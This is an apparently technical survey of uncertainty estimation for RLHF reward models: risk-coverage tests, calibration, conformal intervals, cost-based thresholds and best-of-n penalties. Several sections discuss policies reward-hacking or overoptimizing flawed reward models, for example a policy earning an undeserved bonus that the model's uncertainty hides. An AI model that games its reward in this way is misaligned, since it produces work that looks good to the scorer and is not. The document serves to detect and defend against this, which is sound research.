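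If a developer has only a general-purpose language model, the sound option that needs the least compute is probably to train it once as a reward model and then add a Bayesian head. A LoRA ensemble's extra passes are justified if there are few responses or scoring happens offline, for example when a developer filters preference pairs before DPO. In PPO, the reward model scores every new response, so eight passes each time could be impractical. Full ensembles make sense mainly for developers with enough compute to train and run several large models, and even then the models can share errors that their disagreement doesn't reveal.

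## Testing whether high variance marks wrong rewards

The models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong reward, and a single variance head can predict low variance for a response unlike any in its training data. Disagreement alone is also weak evidence that a reward is wrong. For example, the ten models that Banerjee and colleagues ran on RewardBench might disagree as much about pairs they rank correctly as about pairs they rank wrongly. Developers therefore need to check an uncertainty measure against labels before they use it to flag rewards.

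### The risk-coverage curve

The test uses labelled pairs held out from training. The reward model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred response the higher mean reward. The developer also calculates one uncertainty for each pair, ideally the variance of the difference between the two rewards, and keeps a growing share of the pairs, starting with the least uncertain. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the pairs kept against the share kept. If the uncertainty measure is useful, the curve starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate when all the pairs are kept. Random uncertainties give a flat curve at that overall rate.

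Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 pairs with 80% accuracy, so it makes 200 errors. If it is 90% accurate on the less uncertain half, it makes 50 errors there and 150 in the other half, where its accuracy is 70%. Chance can't explain the difference, since a random half would contain about 100 errors, with a standard deviation of about 6. But flagging the more uncertain half is still imprecise, because the model ranks 350 of those 500 pairs correctly. A perfect measure would assign all 200 errors higher uncertainty than any correctly ranked pair.

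A common one-number summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pair has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If the developer knew only which half each pair fell into and counted each tie as one half, the AUROC in the example would be 0.66.

### The score margin as a baseline

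A reward model without a variance head can produce the same result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.2 between two rewards (the score margin) implies a 90% chance that the ranking is right, and a gap of 0.85 implies 70%. Suppose these probabilities are accurate, and half the pairs have the larger gap and half the smaller. Sorting the pairs by score margin then gives the same 90% and 70% accuracy as in the example. A variance head that achieves the same split easily beats random selection but adds nothing to the score margin, which the developer already had.

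The developer should draw at least three curves from the same mean rewards, one with the pairs in random order, one with them sorted by margin and one with them sorted by variance. A fourth curve can combine the two signals by dividing the margin by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance of the difference. With $v = 7.6$, a margin of 2.2 shrinks to 1.1 and the predicted probability falls from 90% to 75%. If the combined curve is no lower than the margin curve, the variance doesn't help choose pairs, at least when combined this way. The developer can also group pairs with similar margins and check whether the high-variance pairs in each group are wrong more often.

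*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) shows how much a simple baseline can matter when testing ensembles of world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. For predictions one step ahead in familiar situations, disagreement between the models identified the worst quarter of errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Both disagreement and error grow over longer predictions, and when the analysis pooled all the steps, a baseline that only counted steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

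Telling two good rankings apart takes more data than showing that one beats random selection. Suppose the half of the 1,000 pairs chosen by variance contains 40 errors, the half chosen by margin contains 50, and the two halves share 350 pairs. The difference comes from the 150 pairs unique to each half. If about 20% of those are errors, chance produces differences of around 7, so a lead of 10 is weak evidence. With 4,000 pairs and the same proportions, the lead would be 40 errors, while chance would produce differences of about 14.

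A serious limitation of the margin is that it requires two responses. PPO scores a single response, so variance could be useful there even if it performs worse than the margin on pairs.

### Noisy labels

A variance can also do well on this test without identifying any mistakes by the model. If raters split 60 to 40 over a pair, a model that predicts that split exactly will still disagree with 40% of the labels. A head that has learned which pairs divide raters will assign those pairs a high variance, and the curve will slope in the right direction. RewardBench has less of this problem because most of its pairs have a checkable reason for the preference.

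For single responses, the developer can compare the predicted mean $\mu$ with the average $\bar y$ of several ratings. Disagreement among raters still adds to the squared difference, but averaging divides its contribution by the number of ratings. If the ratings have a true variance of 1.5, averaging four of them leaves a squared difference of 0.375 on average, even when the predicted mean is perfect. Subtracting an estimate of this contribution gives an estimate of the model's squared error. This estimate is too noisy for one response, but the developer can average it over all responses with a high predicted variance and compare the result with the average for the rest.

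Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, dealt with noisy labels in another way. They trained a reward model on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, with labels drawn at random from those probabilities. Since they knew the correct probability for every pair, they could measure the ensemble's error separately from the label noise. They measured error with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

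The variance of the members' predicted probabilities had a rank correlation with this error of about 0.25 with three members, and the highest correlation was 0.36, with 42 members. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The best ensemble's uncertainty therefore accounted for about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in error, which is better than chance but far too weak to identify individual mistakes reliably.

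Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble for active learning, in which the model's predictions determine which pairs people label. After 4,096 labels, neither choosing the pairs with the highest variance nor choosing those with predicted probabilities closest to 50% (the margin baseline) gave a significantly better reward model than choosing pairs at random.

They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Most current ensembles of reward models start the same way. But the experiments covered only summaries, and the language models had at most 1.3 billion parameters. The correlation rose modestly with model size, so a larger model might do somewhat better.

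### Calibration error and the four classes of RewardUQ

The ensemble's predicted probabilities were well calibrated even though its variance was a poor guide to error. Calibration asks whether events with a stated probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. To measure it, a developer sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability and calculates the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m - p_m\rvert$$

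Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ the total number, $p_m$ the average predicted probability in the bin and $f_m$ the observed frequency. If 500 pairs have a predicted probability of 95% and the model ranks 90% of them correctly, and another 500 have a predicted probability of 75% and it ranks 70% of them correctly, the calibration error is 0.05. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% to every pair has an error of zero, but its probabilities can't separate reliable rankings from unreliable ones, so a low calibration error doesn't guarantee a good risk-coverage curve.

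*RewardUQ* extends calibration to intervals. Each response gets the interval $r \pm \beta u$, where $u$ is its uncertainty and $\beta$ is a fixed multiplier. The smallest and largest reward gaps that two intervals allow give lower and upper bounds on the preference probability. Responses A and B from the first example have means of 3.0 and 3.6 and standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.5. With a multiplier of 1, B's reward minus A's is between −1.3 and 2.5, so the probability that a rater prefers B is between 21% and 92%. The bound calibration error measures only how far observed frequencies fall outside such bounds, so bounds of 0% and 100% always have an error of zero.

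Intervals that are too wide do badly on a different measure. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two intervals don't overlap, and then divides the pairs into four classes. If the model in the worked example is confident about exactly the less uncertain half, the classes are:

| | Ranked correctly | Ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 450 | 50 |
| Not confident | 350 | 150 |

The confident errors are the dangerous ones, because nothing warns the developer about them. To compare methods, *RewardUQ* combines the classes in a ranking score:

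$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{a+\alpha(1-a)} - \frac{CF}{(1-a)+\alpha a}$$

$CT$ is the share of all pairs that are confident and true, $CF$ is the share that are confident and false, $a$ is the accuracy, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that shifts the emphasis from confidence to accuracy. The published comparison uses $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives the worked example a score of 0.40.

A model that reports no uncertainty can get the same score. If every interval has zero width, all 1,000 predictions are confident, 800 are right, and the score is again 0.40. At 90% accuracy, such a model would score 0.62. The comparison depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the model with useful intervals scores 0.31 and the one without them scores 0, but with $\alpha = 1$ the model without them scores higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.40. A high ranking score may therefore reflect accurate rewards more than informative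 uncertainties.

The margin also has a large influence, because two intervals are separate when the reward gap exceeds $\beta(u_1+u_2)$. If every response had the same uncertainty, this condition would be a threshold on the margin. *RewardUQ* mentions the margin as an existing measure of preference uncertainty but tests neither it nor a constant uncertainty. Its results therefore don't show how much information the estimated uncertainties add beyond the margin.

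### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compares small heads on a frozen backbone, LoRA ensembles, dropout on a DPO-trained policy, and the Bayesian linear head. The backbones are general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and reward models built from Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion. LoRA ensembles and dropout need more computation, so their tests stop at 4 billion parameters. The three training sets are UltraFeedback with about 62,000 pairs, a Skywork dataset with about 77,000, and the Tulu 3 preference mixture with about 273,000. All final tests use RewardBench.

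The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads beat it when the training data were UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the backbone mattered more than the method. Backbones already trained as reward models gave higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions. The ranking score depends directly on accuracy, so part of their advantage is not evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

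Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, and the share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns to overconfidence in larger models. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, but they were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

The methods differed much less in calibration. Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04. The clearest exception was the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the bound error rose sharply. The methods scored similarly partly because the search for settings first discarded any with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data from UltraFeedback.

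The comparison leaves out heads that predict a mean and a variance, such as URM's. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has a fixed true reward and that all the randomness in raters' choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so a variance output for rater disagreement doesn't fit its framework. It also doesn't use the uncertainties to train policies. A developer can use the results to choose a backbone for a Bayesian head or an ensemble, but they are not evidence for or against probabilistic value heads.

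### Unfamiliar inputs

Most of the evidence on heads that predict a variance comes from the papers that introduced them. A common test is to give the reward model unfamiliar inputs and check whether its uncertainty rises.

Lou and colleagues tested URM on numerical calculations, which raised both its variance and the disagreement within its ensemble. The appendix lists three multiplications of random numbers, all with correct answers: 21,343 × 39,414 = 841,213,002, 233 × 6,124 = 1,426,892 and 713 × 4,104 = 2,926,152. A reward model would be right to score these answers highly, however large its variance. The test therefore shows that URM's uncertainty rises on unusual inputs, but not that it marks wrong rewards.

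The ordinary data may also make the contrast larger than it would be in use. Lou and colleagues chose examples with consistent scores from HelpSteer 2, the model's training set, and training by maximum likelihood should produce low variances on those examples. The HelpSteer 2 examples are also conversations in full sentences, while the multiplications are bare equations, so the difference in variance might come from the format. A stricter test would mix correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of problem, then check whether the model ranks them wrongly more often when the variance is high.

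Lou and colleagues come closer to this in a second experiment with 2,000 held-out prompts. They removed responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold and measured how accurately the model ranked the rest. Accuracy rose as they lowered the threshold, both for URM, using the sum of its attribute variances, and for the ensemble, using the largest reward gap between members. This is the best direct evidence that URM's variance is related to wrong rewards. But they plot accuracy against the threshold, which doesn't show how many responses a developer would lose. They also don't compare the result with filtering by margin, so the improvement could be no larger than a scalar model would achieve by dropping the pairs with the closest rewards.

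Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested PURM on a wider range of unfamiliar material. They trained it on four general preference datasets and measured its average uncertainty on RewardBench's chat category, two mathematics datasets, legal questions, and questions in Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was lower on the chat data than on the other five sets. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models and a model with several variance heads each gave nearly the same uncertainty on all six sets.

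PURM's overlap measure depends on the means as well as the variances. The chat category pairs clearly good responses with clearly worse ones, which pushes the means apart and lowers the overlap. A dataset of uniformly competent answers to mathematics problems would have similar means and a high overlap, even if the reward model scored every answer correctly. The ensemble may also have been at a disadvantage, because its uncertainty was the standard deviation of the five models' rewards, and Sun and colleagues mention no step to centre them. Without centring, arbitrary differences between the models' zero points could have hidden real disagreement.

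Sun and colleagues leave RewardBench's hard chat pairs out of their uncertainty test, although including them would have made it more demanding. PURM ranks only 50.2% of these pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing, compared with 96.4% of the ordinary chat pairs. An uncertainty that marks wrong rewards should therefore be much higher on hard chat. The paper does report PURM's loss on hard chat, which is the average negative log of the probability it gave to the correct choice. This loss is 1.02, whereas a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have a loss of only 0.69, so PURM is confidently wrong about many of these pairs.

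Sun and colleagues say the reward results do not involve uncertainty, so the loss probably comes from the means alone. Recalculating it with the variances would be a simple test. If the variances are high on the pairs PURM gets wrong, the loss should fall towards 0.69.

### Flipped labels and the role of the means

Sun and colleagues also tested whether PURM detects noise in the labels. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of the training pairs and trained a new model each time. PURM's uncertainty rose until half of the labels were flipped, then fell. This is the right pattern because a dataset with every label flipped is as consistent as the original. The ensemble and the model with several variance heads did not show this pattern.

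The means alone could produce the same curve. Suppose raters originally prefer one response to another 90% of the time, and every response always has a standard deviation of 1. Flipping labels changes the preference rate that the model has to fit, and the gap between the means adjusts:

| Share of labels flipped | Preference rate in the data | Gap between means | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.94 | 0.34 |
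| 25% | 70% | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 30% | −1.13 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.94 | 0.34 |

The overlap rises and falls as it did in the experiment, even though the variance never changes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a standard deviation of 1 attached to every reward would pass the test, so the experiment can't show that PURM's variance output has learned anything about the noise.

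Sun and colleagues prefer the overlap to the standard deviation because a response with a wide distribution can still have a clear rank. But the competing models had to rely on the standard deviation or variance of their rewards, without the means. A like-for-like comparison could calculate the overlap for all three models, or plot PURM's average standard deviation by itself.

The ensemble's failure on this test is also less damaging than it looks, because disagreement between its members is meant to measure gaps in the training data, and flipping labels leaves the amount of data unchanged. With enough data, all five models should learn to predict the same probability for a pair, close to 50%.

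### Scores on the most confident half

Pan and colleagues compared many more methods. They tested UARM, their quantile-based reward model, on ratings from three datasets, using the width of its calibrated interval as the uncertainty. For each method, they ranked the test responses by that method's uncertainty and kept the least uncertain half. The main metric is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect.

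| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM leads on all three datasets and has the lowest squared and absolute errors. The random-half results come from a model with no uncertainty estimate and are averaged over five draws.

Every method is scored on a different set of responses, however, and this makes $R^2$ hard to compare. The formula is

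$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the labels}}$$

and both quantities refer to the half that the method chose. Rearranging it gives the variance of the labels in each half. For UltraFeedback, the table below includes conformalized quantile regression, a competing method that also predicts intervals:

| Method | $R^2$ | Mean squared error | Implied label variance |
|---|---|---|---|
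| Random half | 0.563 | 1.481 | 3.39 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.623 | 0.406 | 1.08 |
| UARM | 0.794 | 0.383 | 1.86 |

UARM's squared error is only about 6% lower than that of conformalized quantile regression, but its $R^2$ is far higher because the labels in its half of the responses vary more. If conformalized quantile regression had the same label variance as UARM and its own error stayed the same, its $R^2$ would be 0.78. Most of UARM's apparent lead in $R^2$ over this method therefore comes from the choice of responses.

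A method can also achieve a low squared error by keeping responses with nearly identical labels, which are easy to predict. Both methods in the table chose halves whose labels vary much less than those of a random half, which may explain part of their improvement over it. Responses with consistent ratings also have smaller errors because their labels are less noisy, even when the predicted means are no better.

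The metrics also cover only the half of the responses that each method selects, so they can't show why a method does well. Its predictions may be better for all responses, or its uncertainty may pick out the ones it predicts well. Applying every uncertainty measure to one shared set of predictions would isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure, as would reporting each method's error on the full test set and on the half it rejected. The results support UARM as a complete system for scoring familiar responses and choosing which scores to keep, but they are weaker evidence that its interval width flags unreliable rewards better than the alternatives do.

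### Responses from a trained policy

Good results on held-out pairs may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores responses that the policy has learned to write to earn high rewards. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* found that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point and adds that ensembles are more robust when their members come from different pretraining runs than when they differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

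If the members of an ensemble agree on the training distribution but disagree on the policy's responses, the policy is producing responses that the training data don't cover. But the responses with the most disagreement don't necessarily have the most inaccurate rewards.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for a link to the errors themselves. They calculate uncertainty from the last hidden state $e$ with a formula much like the Bayesian head's:

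$$u = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum e_i e_i^\top$$

The sum runs over every chosen and rejected response in the training data, and $b$ is a constant for the whole dataset. Under strong assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, they prove that with high probability the reward's error is at most $u$ plus a constant. Because this is only an upper limit, a response with a large $u$ can still have an accurate reward, so the proof doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

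They therefore checked the measure in a synthetic setup where they knew the true rewards. They report that the uncertainty accurately captured the gap between true and predicted reward and signalled reward hacking. This result is encouraging for measures based on the last hidden state, and the experiment covers the situation that matters for reinforcement learning. However, it did not test URM, PURM or UARM, and true rewards in a synthetic setup may be easier to learn than human preferences.

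$M$ also adds up individual responses, whereas the matrix in the Bayesian head adds up differences between two responses. Suppose the training data contain 100 comparisons in which both responses are in French, and one entry of the hidden state is 1 for French and 0 otherwise. That entry cancels in each difference, so the comparisons contain no information about the reward for writing in French. Yet $M$ includes all 200 French responses, and with $\lambda = b = 1$ the uncertainty in that direction is 0.07 instead of 1. A policy that learned to answer everything in French could therefore have low uncertainty by this measure even if the reward model gave French responses an undeserved bonus.

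A test on policy samples also has to avoid the problem in the study of world models. As a policy trains, it moves further from the original data, so average uncertainty and average error may both rise. Any quantity that increases during training, even the number of updates, would then appear to predict the errors. Developers can avoid this by saving the policy at several stages and drawing a separate risk-coverage curve for each. At each stage they would sample several responses per prompt, collect new human judgements or use questions with checkable answers, and compare the variance with the margin. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work and warn that a large shift in the policy's responses could make UARM's calibration less reliable.

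## Setting a threshold and handling flagged rewards

Even if predictive variance ranks errors well, a developer still has to choose a threshold for flagging rewards and decide what to do with the flagged ones. The right rule depends on whether the developer is judging one response or choosing between two.

### One score or two

Suppose a developer collects responses for fine-tuning and keeps those with a reward above 2.5. Response A from the first example has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so it has an 89% chance of exceeding this threshold. Response B has a higher mean of 3.6, but its chance is only 77% because its standard deviation is 1.5. With a threshold of 4, B's chance is 39% and A's is below 1%. A larger variance therefore lowers a response's chance of passing when the threshold is below its mean and raises it when the threshold is above its mean.

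A choice between A and B depends on the difference between their rewards. Its mean is 0.6, and if the errors are independent, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 1.5^2} = 1.55$. The probability that B is better is then

$$P(B > A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.6}{1.55}\right) \approx 0.65$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. If the standard deviations measure uncertainty about each response's average rating, B has a 65% chance of having the higher average. If they measure disagreement among raters, a random rating of B exceeds a random rating of A 65% of the time, and there may be no doubt at all that B has the higher average.

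The 90% intervals run from 2.3 to 3.7 for A and from 1.1 to 6.1 for B. Because they overlap, *RewardUQ* would not count the ranking as confident. This test is strict, and a developer who discards every pair that fails it will lose many reliable comparisons. For example, if two responses have standard deviations of 0.5 and means 1.5 apart, their 90% intervals overlap, yet the probability that the higher-scoring one is better is 98%.

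Errors in two responses to the same prompt are often correlated. A reward model that misunderstands the question, for example, may score both answers too high. With a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

The table shows the probability that B is better for a gap of 0.6.

| Correlation of errors | Standard deviations 0.4 and 1.5 | Both standard deviations 1.5 |
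|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 71% | Above 99% |

Correlation between the errors hardly matters for A and B, because A's error cannot cancel most of B's. When the standard deviations are equal, correlation can turn a doubtful comparison into a nearly certain one. The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained imply correlations of about 0.7 on chat pairs and 0.99 on reasoning pairs, if both responses' errors have the same variance. Part of that correlation comes from each model's arbitrary zero point.

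An ensemble directly gives the variance of the difference between two rewards, as does a Bayesian head applied to the difference between two hidden states. A head like URM's gives a variance for each reward but not the correlation between their errors. A developer with held-out pairs of rated responses can estimate that correlation by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation, then correlating the two responses' scaled errors across prompts.

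### Rescaling the variance

All these probabilities assume that the standard deviations have the right size. The simplest correction multiplies every variance by one number, which the developer calculates from $n$ held-out ratings:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{v_i}$$

If the squared errors average 2.25 times the predicted variances, $c$ is 2.25 and every standard deviation grows by half. The standard deviations of A and B become 0.6 and 2.25, and the probability that B is better falls from 65% to 60%. With Gaussian errors, 200 ratings are enough to estimate $c$ to within about 10%.

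Rescaling the variances doesn't change their order, so a filter that removes the most uncertain tenth of responses would remove the same ones as before. Rescaling does matter for thresholds on a probability or an interval. It can't fix the variances of URM-Reg, because the training that shrank them never tied their order to the errors.

One factor can also be wrong for every group of responses. Suppose the squared errors match the predicted variances on 80% of the ratings but are six times as large on the other 20%, which concern code. Then $c$ is 2, and the rescaled variances are twice what they should be on ordinary responses but still only a third of what they should be on code. Fitting a separate factor for each topic helps if every topic has enough ratings.

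If the held-out labels are single ratings, the rescaled variance describes where one more rater's score might fall. The variance will be smaller if each label is an average of several ratings, because it then describes where such an average might fall.

### Conformal calibration

Even with the right variance, a Gaussian may be the wrong shape for the errors. Conformal calibration avoids assuming a shape by counting how often held-out ratings fall inside the predicted intervals. Pan and colleagues use it in UARM, whose head predicts quantiles, and set aside 20% of the training data for it. The procedure has five steps:

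1. Train the head to predict $K+1$ quantiles, which divide the reward scale into $K$ intervals of equal predicted probability.
2. For each held-out response, find the narrowest block of $m$ neighbouring intervals, for every $m$ from 1 to $K$.
3. Give the response's rating a conformity score, which is the smallest $m$ whose block contains the rating.
4. Sort the $N$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(1+N)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses the developer accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat m$.
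5. For a new response, report its narrowest block of $\hat m$ intervals. The width of the block is the uncertainty.

Suppose $K$ is 10 and the quantiles for a response are 0.5, 1.5, 2.2, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.5, 3.7, 3.9 and 4.0. The narrowest block of five intervals runs from 3.1 to 4.0, and the narrowest block of six from 2.9 to 4.0. A rating of 3 therefore has a conformity score of 6, and a rating of 2 has a score of 9.

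With 1,000 held-out ratings and $\alpha = 0.1$, the developer takes the 901st smallest score. If that score is 8, a new response with the same quantiles gets the interval from 2.2 to 4.0. Accurate quantiles would give a score of about 9, because nine of the ten intervals should contain 90% of the ratings. A score of 8 therefore means that the head predicted too much spread. Because $\hat m$ can't exceed 10, the procedure can't widen the intervals enough if many ratings fall outside the outermost quantiles.

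A Gaussian head can use a simpler conformity score, the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the 901st smallest score is 2.1, the interval is the mean plus or minus 2.1 standard deviations. For B, the interval would run from 0.45 to 6.75, compared with 1.1 to 6.1 under the Gaussian assumption.

### What the guarantee covers

Pan and colleagues prove that the interval contains the rating of a new response with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof requires the new response and the calibration responses to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if all of them are drawn at random from the same source.

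The guarantee is an average over responses. If the intervals contain 97% of the ratings on four fifths of the responses and 62% on the remaining fifth, the overall coverage is 90%, but a developer who trusts the intervals on that fifth will often be wrong. Pan and colleagues also prove a result about individual responses. It holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, and it assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true distribution of ratings, which is doubtful for unusual responses.

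The proof of average coverage also assumes, without stating it, that each larger block contains the smaller ones. This can fail when raters split into two groups. Suppose six intervals have widths of 0.1, 0.1, 3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The narrowest block of two is at the low end, and the narrowest block of three is at the high end. A rating in the lowest two intervals then has a score of at most 2 but lies outside the reported interval when $\hat m$ is 3. Pan and colleagues rule this out by assuming a distribution with a single peak, but they list that assumption only for the result about individual responses.

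Selecting among responses can break the guarantee even when the responses come from the right source. Suppose 5% of responses have ratings below their intervals because the reward model scored them much too high. Among 16 independent responses to one prompt, there is a 56% chance that at least one has such an error. Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, so it selects these responses far more than 5% of the time.

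Reinforcement learning breaks exchangeability, as Pan and colleagues concede, because the policy's responses move away from the calibration data. A developer can collect new ratings on the current policy's responses and repeat steps 2 to 4, which takes little computation. With 100 new ratings, the true coverage of a 90% interval typically differs from the target by about 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 by about 1. The guarantee then applies to that version of the policy and weakens again as training continues.

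### A threshold from costs

The 90% level is a convention. A threshold should depend on what a wrong reward costs compared with the alternatives. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, $C_w$ the cost of using a wrong ranking, $C_d$ the cost of discarding a pair, and $C_s$ the cost of a second opinion, which is itself wrong with probability $q$. The expected costs are

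$$\text{keep: } p\,C_w \qquad \text{discard: } C_d \qquad \text{second opinion: } C_s + q\,C_w$$

Suppose $C_w$ is 10, $C_d$ is 2, $C_s$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 10%. Keeping a pair then costs less than discarding it if $p$ is below 20%, and less than getting a second opinion if $p$ is below 15%. For A and B, $p$ is 35%, so the expected costs are 3.5 for keeping the pair, 2 for discarding it and 1.5 for getting a second opinion.

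The same costs apply to the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, where the reward model made 50 errors in the less uncertain half and 150 in the more uncertain half.

| What the developer does | Wrong rankings used | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all pairs | 200 | 2,000 |
| Discards the more uncertain half | 50 | 1,500 |
| Gets a second opinion on the more uncertain half | 100 | 1,250 |
| Gets a second opinion on every pair | 100 | 1,500 |

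A second opinion on the less uncertain half would be wasted here, since the reward model is already right on 90% of those pairs. The comparison is sensitive to the second opinion's error rate, $q$, which is probably higher on flagged pairs because many of them are hard for any judge. If $q$ is 20% on the flagged pairs, getting a second opinion on them brings the total to 1,750, and discarding them is better.

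Developers rarely know these costs exactly, but only their ratios matter. Discarding a pair loses little information when thousands of similar pairs exist, and much more when the topic is rare.

The rule requires an error probability, which raw variance doesn't provide. A developer can sort held-out pairs into bands by variance, measure the error rate in each band, and place the threshold at the first band whose error rate exceeds the break-even rate. The average error rate below the threshold is the wrong figure to use, because it may be 10% even when the most uncertain pairs still included are wrong 25% of the time.

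The threshold can be a fixed variance, or it can be set to flag a fixed share of the data, such as the most uncertain half. If variance rises as a policy's responses become less like the reward model's training data, a fixed variance threshold flags more of them, whereas a fixed share flags the same proportion however unreliable the rewards become.

### Discarding uncertain pairs

Lou and colleagues kept a fixed share of preference pairs in their iterative DPO experiment. In each round, the policy wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, URM ranked them, and the policy trained on the less uncertain 50% of the resulting pairs. GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, scoring each pair of answers twice with the order swapped.

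Without the filter, URM gave much worse results than the reward model recommended for that starting model, and the policy degenerated. URM did better than the recommended reward model when the filter was used, which suggests that uncertain pairs did real damage.

But the filter also halved the amount of training in each round. If the policy degenerated because it trained too hard on URM's rewards, training on a random half of the pairs might have helped too. Lou and colleagues don't report results for a random half, or for a filter that keeps the pairs with the largest reward gaps, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using the variance. The recommended reward model also had no filter and might have improved with one.

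Filtering also changes the mix of topics in the data. Suppose 1,000 of 8,000 pairs concern mathematics, and 800 of those fall in the more uncertain half, which the filter removes. Mathematics then makes up 200 of the remaining 4,000 pairs, so its share falls from 12.5% to 5%. URM poses this risk because its variance rises on numerical calculations. Where the variance reflects disagreement among raters, the filter removes divisive questions, and the policy learns little about how to answer them.

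A developer can keep the least uncertain half of the pairs within each topic, which preserves the mix of topics but retains some pairs that a single threshold would have rejected. Comparing the topics, lengths and languages of the data before and after filtering takes little effort and shows whether selecting within topics is necessary.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

In best-of-n sampling, the developer can keep a flagged response in the running but lower its score. A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard deviation from the mean:

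$$\text{score} = \mu - \lambda s$$

A and B tie when $\lambda$ is 0.55. When $\lambda$ is 1, A wins with a score of 2.6 to B's 2.1, even though B has a 65% chance of being better. The penalty makes sense when picking the highest-scoring response from many, though it looks irrational for a single choice between two.

Suppose 100 responses all have a true quality of 3.0. The errors in the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 for half of the responses and 1.5 for the rest. The highest score averages about 3.9 in the reliable half and about 6.4 in the unreliable half. Best-of-n sampling therefore almost always picks an unreliable response, with a score more than 3 points too high. A reliable response with a true quality of 4.5 would usually lose to it. The problem gets worse as n grows, so a $\lambda$ that works for 4 responses may be too small for 500.

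This argument applies only to errors in the mean. If B's standard deviation reflects disagreement among raters, its mean may be accurate, and the penalty favours responses that few people dislike. That can be a reasonable aim, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken reward model.

Lou and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling without a penalty. They used URM and the three-model ensemble to select responses from Llama3-8B-Instruct by predicted reward, and GPT-4 compared the selected responses with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rates rose as n increased. This is evidence that URM's means are useful, but the test did not use the variances.

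Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty, although their uncertainty comes from a prediction error rather than a variance head. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical responses. Its squared error is larger on unusual responses and serves as the uncertainty. They generated up to 512 answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often the selected answer was correct. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, then the accuracy at 512.

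| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest uncertainty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, raising the weight on uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy at 512 answers from 72.5% to 81.0%. Predicting the features of a random network instead of the reward model's own hidden states gave only 74.9% accuracy at a weight of 0.8.

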